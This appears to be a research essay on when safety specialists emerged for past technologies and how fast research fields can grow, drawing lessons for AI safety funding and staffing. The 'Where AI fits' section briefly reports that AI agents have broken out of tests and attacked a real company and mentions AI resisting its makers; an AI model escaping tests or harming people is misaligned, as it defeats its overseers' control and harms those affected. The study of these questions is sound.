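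*Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed English and Dutch work from 1979 to 1988. It found that major disasters generated new knowledge about process safety, which overtook occupational safety as the leading branch of the field. Media attention also pushed companies to replace fairly simple safety systems with more professional ones. But researchers could explain past disasters better than they could predict new ones. The study can't show how much of the growth came from disasters alone, because companies were also adopting quality control methods that shaped safety management, and the review left out changes in the law.

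### Did safety have to wait for the technology to mature?

Shields thinks safety gained priority as each technology matured. He argues that a poor safety record became a barrier to wider use once improvements came in small steps. He also mentions pressure from organised workers.

The two parts of this explanation rarely fit the same case. Steamboat engines had a standard design by the end of the 1830s, before the effective law of 1852, but explosions didn't stop passengers from travelling. Car design had settled long before crash research began, and car sales kept growing despite the deaths. Airlines feared that crashes would put off customers, but aircraft were changing quickly in 1926. ICI hired its process safety adviser while chemical plants were rapidly getting larger.

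People also recognised and debated dangers long before technologies matured. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the 19th Century*, describes French disputes over vaccination, gas lighting, railways and chemical works. When smallpox vaccination began in France in 1800, critics objected that nobody knew its long-term effects, and one doctor wanted eight to ten years of observation before more people were vaccinated. In the 1820s, Parisians opposed a gas tank ten times bigger than London's biggest. They said insurers would cover neither the tank nor the houses around it. The government allowed the tank but imposed strict technical requirements.

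France also treated boilers differently from Britain. Between the 1820s and the 1860s, its state mining engineers kept a register of boilers, inspected them every year and investigated every explosion in detail. These engineers had other duties, so they may not count as safety specialists, but they did this work decades before Fairbairn's association. The difference was in what each government was willing to do, since French boilers were no more mature than British ones.

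Lawsuits could also improve safety when victims were able to win. Near Marseille, acid fumes from soda factories damaged crops, and some landowners won up to 80,000 francs. One manufacturer responded by running the fumes through half-mile tunnels in chalk hills, which absorbed the acid. According to Fressoz, this practice lasted only while the neighbours kept watch and threatened to sue, and factories elsewhere went on polluting.

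Boudia and Jas (2007), in *Risk and Risk society in Historical Perspective*, say that professional scientific experts on such hazards emerged in the last third of the nineteenth century. The bodies that enforced new laws needed people who could test food, measure pollution and give evidence. These experts got steady work because someone had a legal duty that required their skills, not just because people recognised the danger.

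### Who suffers the loss

The delay seems to have depended largely on whether the people who could pay for specialists also suffered from the accidents. Air forces lost pilots and ICI lost plants, so they hired specialists fairly soon after the problem became serious for them. Factory owners and carmakers lost little when workers or drivers died, and the delay was about fifty years. Five cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the expectation that AI companies will pay to prevent failures that hurt their customers before they pay to prevent harm to strangers. Accidents with these technologies also killed people repeatedly while there was still time to learn from them, whereas scientists raised alarms early about nuclear power and genetic engineering.

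When the losses fell on other people, advocates tried to make those with money and power care about them. Fairbairn used the prospect of government inspection to recruit boiler owners, and Nader helped make car design a political problem for Congress. British unions failed when they asked for tests of boiler operators. A rising death toll helped Fairbairn make his case, and road deaths and crash research helped Nader make his. The Senate subcommittee had begun its hearings on car safety before Nader's book came out, so Congress might well have acted without him a few years later. But around 50,000 people were dying on the roads each year, so even a short delay would have mattered.

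## Have safety specialists ever come before the accidents?

Nuclear energy and genetic engineering are the usual examples of foresight about a dangerous technology. In both fields, scientists warned of the danger before an accident had killed anyone, and a few people were already working on safety full-time. Nanotechnology and computer security are similar examples. But in all four cases, the first specialists had learned from a similar, older problem.

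| Technology | First wide use | First well-known deaths | First specialists | First lasting body | Similar earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, US | 1945 for weapons, 1960s for power | 1945 | 1942 | Reactor Safeguard Committee, 1947 | X-ray and radium injuries |
| Genetic engineering | late 1970s | none among the public; a trial patient in 1999 | army biosafety staff, by 1955 | federal advisory committee, 1974 | laboratory infections |
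| Nanotechnology | 2000s | none generally accepted | early 2000s | US government research centre, 2004 | asbestos and air pollution |
| Computer security | 1970s | hard to establish; first famous attack in 1988 | about 1970 | US Defense Department centre, 1981 | spying |

### Nuclear energy

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays in 1895, and reports of eye and skin injuries followed within a year, according to Lambert's *Radiation*. Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904. Around then William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use less radiation, but they often ignored him. In the 1920s women who had painted luminous dials with radium began to develop bone cancer. By 1934, more than 200 radiologists had died of cancers that people blamed on radiation.

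These deaths led to committees but not to a profession. The British Roentgen Society formed one in April 1899 to collect evidence of harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* recounts how the London radiologist's death in 1921 prompted another. In 1934 an American committee recommended the country's first numerical limit on exposure. But the members of these committees all had other jobs. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) says that few people spent even half their time on radiation protection before the Second World War.

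That changed at the University of Chicago in 1942, when Arthur Compton's laboratory was preparing to build the first reactor. His physicists knew that many early experimenters had died young, and they were about to handle materials millions of times more radioactive. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014) quotes Compton as saying that the physicists' own worry was the real reason he set up a health division. Kathren and Tarr trace the health physics profession to a group of eight people there. Their leader, Ernest Wollan, was the first to call himself a health physicist, according to Frame's *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project (ca.1943)*. The National Park Service's *Health Physics* explains that the name was meant to hide what the group did.

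The group started three years before the first fatal nuclear accident, in which a physicist at Los Alamos received a lethal dose of radiation. But radiation from other sources had already killed people. The group came 38 years after Dally's death, which is not much better than the half-century it took for factory boilers to get specialists. The Chicago physicists probably got specialists sooner because the government badly needed those physicists alive and working, whereas nobody with money had depended on dial painters in the same way.

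The specialists soon lost some of their influence. In spring 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, created a separate military medical section with authority over the Chicago group. He thought the scientists' efforts to define uncertain hazards might slow the work.

#### Building a profession

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, needed many more people trained in radiation protection. Its laboratory at Oak Ridge had taught the subject since 1944, and the AEC also paid for fellowships. Elda Anderson, who took over the training in 1949, encouraged her students to see themselves as a separate profession. In 1952 one of them, Saul Harris, used a trade magazine to propose a professional society. The magazine's editors saw no need for one, and an official of the industrial hygienists' association replied that radiation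 protection was just a new part of occupational health.

At a conference in Ohio in June 1955, health physicists, who specialize in radiation safety, voted 180 to 15 to form the Health Physics Society. It had 628 members a year later and nearly 3,000 by 1966, though some members may not have worked in the field full-time. Eleven of the 13 people on its first permanent board came from the Atomic Energy Commission or projects it sponsored.

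This was deliberate field-building, and it seems to have worked well. But the AEC was training people for jobs it was creating itself, which is much easier than training people and hoping somebody will hire them.

#### When the reactor committee said no

In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, chaired first by the physicist Edward Teller, to judge the safety of new reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*. Wellock (2014), in *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, reports Teller's view that the committee had to test each design on paper because a real mistake might be a catastrophe, which ruled out learning by trial and error. Each designer had to describe the worst plausible accident and show that the reactor would prevent or contain it.

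North Carolina State College worked on safety before running the first civilian reactor. It chose a design that made a runaway chain reaction very unlikely and added dense concrete shielding against sabotage. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't deliver the enriched fuel until the college had settled every outstanding safety question, and the reactor started in September 1953.

The committee had less success when its advice threatened a project the AEC badly wanted. In 1956 a group of power companies asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee replied that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve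 construction, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before the reactor ran. One of the majority said that waiting might delay a very important programme (Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*).

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records that some of the reactor's fuel melted on 5 October 1966, and that the companies were still preparing to restart it more than three years later. The accident injured nobody. It only partly vindicates the committee, which had said in 1956 that it knew too little, but had not predicted this particular failure.

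The dispute gave the committee more power. In 1957 Congress made it permanent by law and required the AEC to publish its advice on each reactor. Congressional staff also considered separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Even the committee's members were part-time consultants.

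### Genetic engineering

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and two colleagues reported joining the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a common gut bacterium. Other researchers soon found ways to use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism, and some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In April 1974 Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee, which recommended that scientists pause the most dangerous experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) appoint an advisory committee, and that researchers hold an international conference, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

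*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that about 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that recombinant DNA research should continue under strict rules, and NIH issued its guidelines the following year. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) says that everyone observed the pause, though many scientists disliked it. Berg is not a neutral witness, but he had good reasons to expect cooperation, because the pause covered only certain experiments, it lasted less than a year, and researchers wanted to write the rules before somebody else did.

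#### Rules or specialists?

The scientists who called for the pause were molecular biologists, and most of them went back to molecular biology. There were already specialists in handling microbes safely, because the US Army had needed them for its biological weapons programme. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, describes a first conference in April 1955, when 14 people from three army sites met at Camp Detrick in Maryland. All of them needed a secret clearance. Camp Detrick's safety division had 25 to 30 staff, making it the largest biological safety organisation up to that time.

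These specialists had learned from infections among laboratory workers. In one accident, someone dropped a glass dish of bacteria and five people caught tularaemia, two of whom became obviously ill. Barbeito and a colleague repeated the accident with 20 dishes of a different microbe and recovered it from the air 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less of the microbe when dropped, so the laboratory switched to plastic. Its managers could take this advice at little cost, and their own staff benefited.

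By 1966 universities, hospitals and private companies were attending the conferences. The second part of Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* reports that by 1971 the National Cancer Institute had a biohazards office, whose staff inspected contractors' laboratories and advised on their design. Many laboratory workers found the safety cabinets it recommended too restrictive.

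Asilomar therefore mainly gave more work to an existing profession. In 1978, revised NIH guidelines required institutions to appoint a biological safety officer for work that needed the tightest containment. The specialists' association dates only from 1984, according to WordDisk's *American Biological Safety Association*.

It isn't clear that the precautions prevented a disaster. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who saw no risk in 1975 now seem to have been right. NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The case shows that scientists can organise precautions before an accident, though the danger here may never have been large.

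Berg doubts that the method would work for later disputes over genetics, because more people now have money at stake or hold firm moral objections. The conference also left out biological weapons and gene therapy, which made agreement easier but postponed some of the hardest questions.

### Nanotechnology

NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, had mostly studied hazards after workers met them. Its *Emerging Technologies and the Safety and Health of Working People* (2006) set out a new approach, which was to look for hazards while a technology was still developing and persuade designers to remove them. The first test it chose was nanotechnology, which uses materials with features smaller than about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair.

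Toxicologists could start quickly because they had long studied the tiny particles in exhaust fumes. NIOSH cites, for example, a study of such particles and daily deaths in the German city of Erfurt. Asbestos was another reason to worry about carbon nanotubes, some of which are long, thin fibres. In 2008 researchers reported that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. The specialists had their own journal, *Nanotoxicology*, from 2007.

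The US government also reported safety research as a separate part of its nanotechnology budget. In 2006 this part was about $38 million, or roughly 3% of the total. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, examined the individual grants and judged that only about $13 million went to work mainly about risk. If a researcher cost $200,000 a year, $38 million would pay for 190 people and $13 million for 65. No law set a minimum share for safety research, so its funding was not guaranteed.

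In 2009 Chinese doctors reported that seven women had fallen ill after working with nanoparticles in a badly ventilated factory, and that two had died. Other scientists doubted that nanoparticles were the cause, because the women had also breathed other chemicals. The specialists had come before any death was firmly linked to nanoparticles, but they had little power. NIOSH recommended a limit for carbon nanotubes in workplace air in 2013, but employers have no legal duty to follow it.

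### Computer security

In the 1960s, people began sharing computers from separate terminals. The US Defense Department worried that a user without a clearance might read someone else's secrets, so it set up a task force under Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. In a report finished in 1970, the task force warned that existing technology couldn't protect secrets on a computer that was open to people without clearances.

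The armed forces then paid for research. Teams of specialists tried to break into military computers and usually succeeded. A 1972 study for the Air Force described a program that didn't check where it was writing data, so a user could overwrite part of the system and take control. The Defense Department opened a computer security centre in 1981. But most commercial buyers cared more about price and features than security, and manufacturers mostly built what those buyers wanted.

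On 2 November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. It spread partly by exploiting a type of mistake that the Air Force study had described 16 years earlier. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency was funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such attacks.

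Many more companies hired security staff in the following decade. Some were reacting to the worm and later attacks, but they were also moving their business online, so they had more to lose each year. The early specialists had supplied much of the theory, but they had little effect on most computers until computer buyers were losing money.

### Missiles and consumer chemicals

System safety is the practice of finding and removing hazards across a whole product while engineers are still designing it. Its specialists came after many aircraft crashes but before most missile programmes. Wickham and Moore (1968), in *The Maturing of Safety Into an Engineering Discipline*, argue that system safety grew in the same pattern as safety for factory workers. Engineers were discussing safety programmes for aircraft makers by 1946. The field grew quickly in the 1960s, after several American missiles blew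 up in their silos and the Air Force began to require safety work in its contracts, so companies that wanted those contracts had to employ people who could do it.

Britain's first chemical safety testers also came late. During the Second World War, manufacturers put new chemicals into consumer goods without finding out whether they were poisonous. *Emergence of a techno-legal specialty* (Coles, 2021) describes how companies then asked the government for advice. The Medical Research Council set up a toxicology unit in 1947, and the chemical company ICI opened its own laboratory the next year.

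The government wanted routine animal tests, but the unit's head, John Barnes, wanted to study how poisons affect the body. He didn't consider himself a toxicologist, and he was pleased that his unit never became a testing laboratory. Companies and officials argued for years about who should pay for routine testing, and a jointly funded laboratory didn't open until 1961. Safety funding can therefore attract good scientists who then work on something more interesting than what the funder needed. AI safety researchers similarly argue about whether to test current models or study more basic questions.

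### What the early cases have in common

The clearest common feature of these groups is that each dealt with a familiar kind of harm. The Chicago physicists knew the dangers of radium, and Camp Detrick's staff had seen colleagues infected. Nanotoxicologists had studied soot, and the Defense Department was used to dealing with spies. Each group could therefore use existing methods from the start and didn't have to persuade a funder that the harm was possible.

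The government funded nearly all of the first specialists. When people followed their advice, the government usually also controlled something developers needed. The AEC could withhold reactor fuel, NIH could refuse a grant, and the Air Force could refuse a contract. NIOSH had no such control over nanotube makers. Control could also work against the specialists, since the general or commission that employed them could overrule them to save time.

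Insiders, who knew what was coming before the public did, raised the alarm about nuclear energy, genetic engineering and shared computers. Berg thinks the biologists won people's trust by asking for limits on their own research. Nanotechnology is a weaker example, because many of its safety researchers came from toxicology and had never made nanomaterials.

Only nanotechnology had anything like a share of the budget reserved for safety, and that share was small and informal. A reserved share may help, but health physics, biosafety and computer security all began without one.

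### Where AI fits

AI's first safety specialists started earlier in their technology's development than any of these. A handful of people were working on the danger around 2000, about two decades before language models could do much. They had no injured workers to examine and no existing profession to borrow from, and nobody had yet seen an AI system resist its makers. They relied instead on arguments about what a very intelligent machine would do, which helps explain why so many AI researchers dismissed them.

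Private donors made this possible. For much of its history the field has had one dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, as health physics had the AEC. But Coefficient Giving can't withhold computer chips the way the AEC withheld fuel. Governments got involved later and still employ a small part of the field. The British and European government bodies at the top of McAleese's 2025 lists make up only about 9% of his total.

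Most of the early warnings also came from outside AI research. Yudkowsky and Bostrom weren't building the leading AI systems of their day, and many respected researchers didn't join them publicly until the 2010s. Insiders now warn about AI regularly, but companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have far more to lose from a pause than Berg's colleagues did in 1974.

AI companies have made only fragile promises to reserve a share of their resources for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, including the work of a new team. It dissolved the team less than a year later. A safety group inside an AI company is in much the same position as the Chicago health division was under Groves, because its employer can overrule it when the work becomes urgent.

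Some parts of AI safety deal with familiar harms. Security engineers know how to contain a hostile program, and companies have tested software for faults for decades. The older cases suggest that these parts, which produce most of the recent papers, would have found specialists without much persuasion. Losing control of AI was an unfamiliar harm, and none of the four technologies acquired full-time specialists in a harm that nobody had seen before, so research on it probably started early because people argued for it and funded it. The history is weaker evidence on whether this research still depends on those people, now that AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked a real company.

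### The limits of the comparison

There are only a few cases, and they aren't independent. The US government paid for the first specialists in all four technologies, and its military did so in three. The programmes even shared equipment. Kruse and Barbeito mention that Camp Detrick's first ventilated suits went to the atomic bomb project in 1944. The apparent general pattern may partly reflect how one rich government acted during a world war and the Cold War.

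Whether safety specialists came before the accidents also depends on when we say a technology began. Health physicists came before nuclear accidents if we start in 1942, but long after the first deaths if we start with X-rays. Similarly, AI safety specialists were remarkably early if we treat AI as a new technology, but they followed decades of faults and break-ins if we treat it as the latest kind of software.

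Boudia and Jas complain that researchers have concentrated on crises and public controversies and shown little interest in the quiet periods between them. Historians could therefore easily miss a few people who worried about a technology in a quiet period and then gave up.

The most serious gap is the technologies that nobody feared. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because existing refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. Scientists didn't realise until 1974 that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Nobody had employed specialists to look for such damage, so chlorofluorocarbons never appear on a list of examples of foresight. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would start with every major technology of a given period, record which ones people feared at the time, and see which acquired safety specialists and which did serious harm.

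## How fast can a research field expand?

Governments and donors can double a research budget in a few years, but the number of good researchers usually grows much more slowly. New people take years to train, and established scientists give up part of the value of their skills and reputation when they change topic. Some of the extra money also goes to higher pay. According to Route Fifty's *How Science Beat the Virus* (2020), the number of biological and medical researchers in the United States rose from 30,000 in 1960 to more than 220,000 in 2010, which is only about 4% a year.

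In 2020 alone, about 245,000 established scientists published on COVID-19. They could enter the field so quickly because they already had training, jobs and laboratories.

### Part of the money goes on pay

The supply elasticity of researchers is the percentage by which their number rises when pay, or funding, rises by 1%. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, with salaries as its only cost. Donors then raise its budget by 50%, from $100 million to $150 million, and competition for staff raises pay by 20%, to $120,000. The budget now covers 1,250 researchers, 25% more than before. The elasticity is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 with respect to pay, and 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 with respect to funding.

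Of the extra $50 million, $20 million goes to raises for the 1,000 people already in the field. Each additional researcher therefore costs the donors $200,000, although she earns only $120,000. The raises may still help, because they discourage people from leaving and students learn that the field pays well.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data on wages and found that government spending on research and development significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay. The effect was largest in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because most research and development spending goes to salaries, he concluded that standard estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a 50% rise in spending that seems to buy 50% more research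 really buys about 33 to 38% more.

Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, provide a rough comparison group. According to Postrel's column *Rerouting the pork barrel*, they didn't get the same raises, so a general boom in engineering pay can't explain the result. But governments that spend more on defence research often buy more weapons too, and weapons makers also need physicists and engineers, so some of the pay rise may have come from those purchases.

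Pay also rose at employers that received no government money. When the government paid for more research by electrical engineers, computer manufacturers had to pay their own engineers more. Goolsbee argues that public spending therefore displaces some private research.

Goolsbee's results describe whole professions, but a small field can grow more easily by recruiting from a large neighboring field. If one in a thousand of CSET's estimated 519,000 American AI developers moved into safety, the field would gain about 500 people, with little effect on the market for AI developers. The elasticity for AI safety as a whole could therefore be well above Goolsbee's estimate, even if the supply of people who can lead a safety team barely responds to pay.

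### Why shortages turn into gluts

Students often choose a degree by looking at today's salaries, but they graduate into a different market. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the cycle that can follow. A shortage of engineers raises pay, which attracts many students. When they graduate several years later, pay falls. Fewer students then enrol, which eventually causes another shortage. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the shape of its supply and demand diagram.

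A small example shows how large the swings can be. Suppose 800 engineers graduate each year and start on $100,000. Each extra $1,000 of starting salary attracts eight more students a year and leads employers to hire ten fewer graduates a year. Degrees take four years. Then employers begin to want 360 more graduates a year at any given salary.

| Years after the jump | Graduates a year | Starting salary |
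|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 800 | $136,000 |
| 4–7 | 1,088 | $107,000 |
| 8–11 | 858 | $130,000 |
| 12–15 | 1,042 | $112,000 |
| eventually | 960 | $120,000 |

The students who enrol just after the jump expect a salary of $136,000 and get $107,000. If students had foreseen a salary of $120,000, 960 would have enrolled each year, and the market would have settled after four years.

*A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (Freeman, 1976) applied the model to the American engineering market from 1948 to 1972. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson repeated the analysis and extended it to 1986. His model tracked first-year enrolments closely, and he found that two important influences on them were research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' pay. This is good evidence that students respond to pay, but weaker evidence that they ignore the future, since students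 who look ahead would also enrol in greater numbers when they expect a boom to last.

Engineering may be unusually prone to the cycle. Kuehn and Salzman point out that engineering students follow a long, fixed curriculum and that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineers' skills. According to the National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), shortages should be short-lived where doctoral students can easily switch to a new research area, but may last where people need a lot of retraining or don't know which areas are opening up.

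Immigration can also shorten the wait. After the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could increase the number of engineers with a lag of no more than a year, according to a later appendix from the National Academies. But recruiting from abroad mostly moves engineers between countries, so it does much less to increase the number of researchers worldwide.

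### What happened when Congress doubled a budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the increase at 76% after inflation, compared with 40% over the previous decade. It uses the episode to show how a sudden rise in funding affects scientists' careers.

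The number of researchers grew much less than the budget. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences, who have finished a doctorate and work in a senior scientist's laboratory, rose by 18%, and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%. Dividing these increases by the 76% rise in funding gives rough elasticities of 0.24 and 0.17. They are rough because some of the growth would have happened anyway, and NIH wasn't the only employer or funder. The gap between postdoc and senior scientist growth was wider in a separate series for biomedical laboratories, where the number of postdocs rose quickly while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed.

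Higher prices explain only a little of this. The price index for biomedical research rose faster than consumer prices, but the NIH budget still grew by 66% after adjusting for that index. The number of the agency's main awards to individual researchers rose by only 19%, from 6,266 in 1998 to 7,450 in 2003, so much of the money must have gone to larger grants or other programmes.

Then the budget stopped growing. It rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and after that not at all. By 2007 it had lost 6.6% of its 2004 value to inflation. More scientists were now competing for less money:

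| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for the main awards | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than before the doubling, although its budget was still far larger in real terms. Grants run for several years, so projects funded during the boom were still using part of the budget. Some of the extra applications came from scientists who applied more than once because they expected to be turned down.

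Young researchers suffered most. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20 to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Most of the others would find research jobs elsewhere, so their training wasn't wasted, but they had prepared for academic careers that mostly didn't exist. The imbalance between postdocs and academic jobs had been growing since the 1980s, and the doubling and the slowdown made it worse.

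It is hard to say how much extra science the money bought. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no obvious jump. But paper counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows how many papers scientists would have published without the doubling.

#### Why a sudden rise costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the glut with the same stock-and-flow equation that applies to AI safety. A field of 1,000 people that loses 10% a year needs 100 entrants a year to stay the same size. To double within a year, it needs 1,100. After that, it needs only 200 a year to stay at 2,000, so most of the training places added for the expansion are no longer needed. If the field instead grows by 200 people a year for five years, it needs 300 entrants in the first year, rising to 380 in the fifth, and then 200 a year, which is a much smaller drop.

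Fast growth also disrupts the work. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, adding 1,000 people in one year causes 1,000² = 1,000,000 units of disruption. Adding 200 a year for five years causes 5 × 200² = 200,000 units, a fifth as much. They therefore recommend slow, steady increases, with temporary support for laboratories when budgets fall.

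Their advice assumes that research done in five years will be worth about as much as research done now. Someone who thinks dangerous AI could arrive in three years might reasonably accept waste and disappointed newcomers to get more researchers sooner.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders can avoid the wait for new graduates by persuading existing scientists to change topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers measured how much this costs. NIH sometimes runs grant competitions that set aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and Myers looked at which scientists applied. For each competition, he compared the money on offer with how closely the subject matched each scientist's earlier work. If scientists ignore a generous competition slightly outside their field but enter a smaller one within it, they must need a lot of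 extra money to change direction.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. NIH's usual grants all pay less than that. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that it took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a change of one standard deviation. That is quite a small change in practice. The American Economic Association reports that familiarity mattered more to applicants than money did.

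These sums are research budgets for staff and equipment, so they don't show how much personal income a scientist would demand. They also come from biomedicine, where a laboratory may have spent years building up its animals, samples and instruments. A machine-learning researcher who changes topic can mostly keep the same computers and programming tools.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed what the winners studied. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

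In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) finds that more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He also notes that hardly any funders pay scientists simply to change focus, since nearly every grant requires them to produce research. AI safety fellowships partly fill that gap by supporting people while they learn.

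### COVID-19, the fastest shift on record

Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for everyone who had written about COVID-19. By August 2021 they found 720,801 people, over 7% of all the authors who had published anything since the start of 2020. To compare diseases, they counted only scientists with at least five full papers in their careers:

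| Disease | Year | Authors that year |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 2020 | 245,222, all new to the subject |
| HIV/AIDS | 2016 | 54,409 |
| Tuberculosis | 2016 | 28,274 |
| H1N1 influenza | 2011 | 13,983 |
| Zika | 2017 | 10,182 |
| Ebola | 2016 | 6,855 |

The figures for the other five diseases are from their busiest years. HIV/AIDS research peaked 35 years after doctors first described the disease, and it never gained more than 17,968 new authors in a year. HIV had killed over 35 million people, so the number of deaths doesn't determine how many scientists respond. COVID-19 threatened the scientists themselves, closed many of their laboratories and attracted about $14 billion for research.

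Most newcomers stayed close to their own fields. In emergency and critical care medicine, 37% of authors published on COVID-19, and in virology 32% did. In physics and astronomy only 1.7% did, though that was more than 5,000 people. But about 28% of those who wrote about COVID-19 did so mainly in a subfield outside the three in which they had published most. An expert on solar cells, for example, wrote about how the disease spread among healthcare workers.

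The headcount exaggerates how much research effort moved. Only 54% of the publications were ordinary research articles, and the rest included letters, editorials and notes. Someone who spent an afternoon on a letter counts as much as someone who spent the year on a vaccine. Ioannidis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether scientists had given up their earlier work or only added a paper. A survey by Myers and his team measured the change in focus more directly. Route Fifty reports that 32% of the 2,500 researchers surveyed in the United States, Canada and Europe said they had shifted their focus towards the pandemic, though those who had shifted may have been more eager to answer.

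Many of them later moved on. A follow-up paper, *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues), counted about 2 million authors by August 2024, but found that COVID-19's share of all publications had peaked and was falling. Moving on was reasonable once vaccines existed and the emergency had eased, but it shows that a rush of authors doesn't necessarily create a lasting field.

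#### The pivot penalty

The quality of COVID-19 research also suffered. Reviews in many subfields found a high proportion of weak studies, and Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that most of the literature may be poor. They worry especially about analyses of medical data where neither the researchers nor the peer reviewers knew much medicine.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to study how other scientists receive work outside an author's usual area. They measured how far each paper departed from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the authors had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less likely their work was to become highly cited. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also applied to scientists who moved into COVID-19 research.

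Citations depend partly on reputation, so researchers who move to a distant field may be cited less than their work deserves because they are unknown there. But large moves also led to lower publication rates, and inventors who moved far from their earlier field had less success in the market, which suggests that lack of expertise explains at least some of the penalty. The penalty is an average, so a few newcomers from distant fields may still make important discoveries.

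### Which of these lessons apply to AI safety?

Machine-learning researchers can start useful safety work much faster than a student can become an engineer, because they already know how to train and test models, and bootcamps such as ARENA take only weeks. The long cycles in the cobweb model should therefore matter less for technical safety than they did for engineering. They could still affect people who respond to the alarm of 2026 by starting a doctorate, since most will finish after 2030.

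The growth in safety papers since 2023 looks a lot like the early COVID-19 response. Many researchers applied familiar methods to chatbots, which had suddenly become important. Interpretability and red-teaming are close to ordinary machine learning, so funders can probably attract people to them cheaply. Agent foundations is much further from it, and Myers's results suggest that a modest grant won't persuade many established researchers to switch. The COVID-19 response also suggests that some newcomers will leave once another subject becomes more exciting, although the danger from AI is unlikely to recede as the pandemic did.

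Goolsbee's argument about displaced research applies to AI safety. AI companies spend far more on capabilities than anyone spends on safety, and they have raised the salaries of the researchers both need. A safety nonprofit has to compete with those salaries, like the computer manufacturer that had to match defence salaries. Its donors may have to give more each year just to keep the same staff.

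The clearest parallel between AI safety and the doubling of the NIH's budget is the shortage of supervisors. The NIH's money quickly produced more postdocs but few extra lab heads, and AI safety fellowships now produce many more junior researchers than employers can supervise. Retraining people quickly doesn't remove this limit, because it doesn't produce supervisors.

Suppose each senior researcher trains two juniors at a time, and all of them stay and become senior after four years. The number of seniors then triples every four years, which is growth of 32% a year. If only one of the two stays, the number doubles every four years, and annual growth is 19%. If both stay and become senior after two years, annual growth is 73%. Nobody has good data on how long juniors take to become senior in AI safety, but a field that trains all its own supervisors would struggle to double every year.

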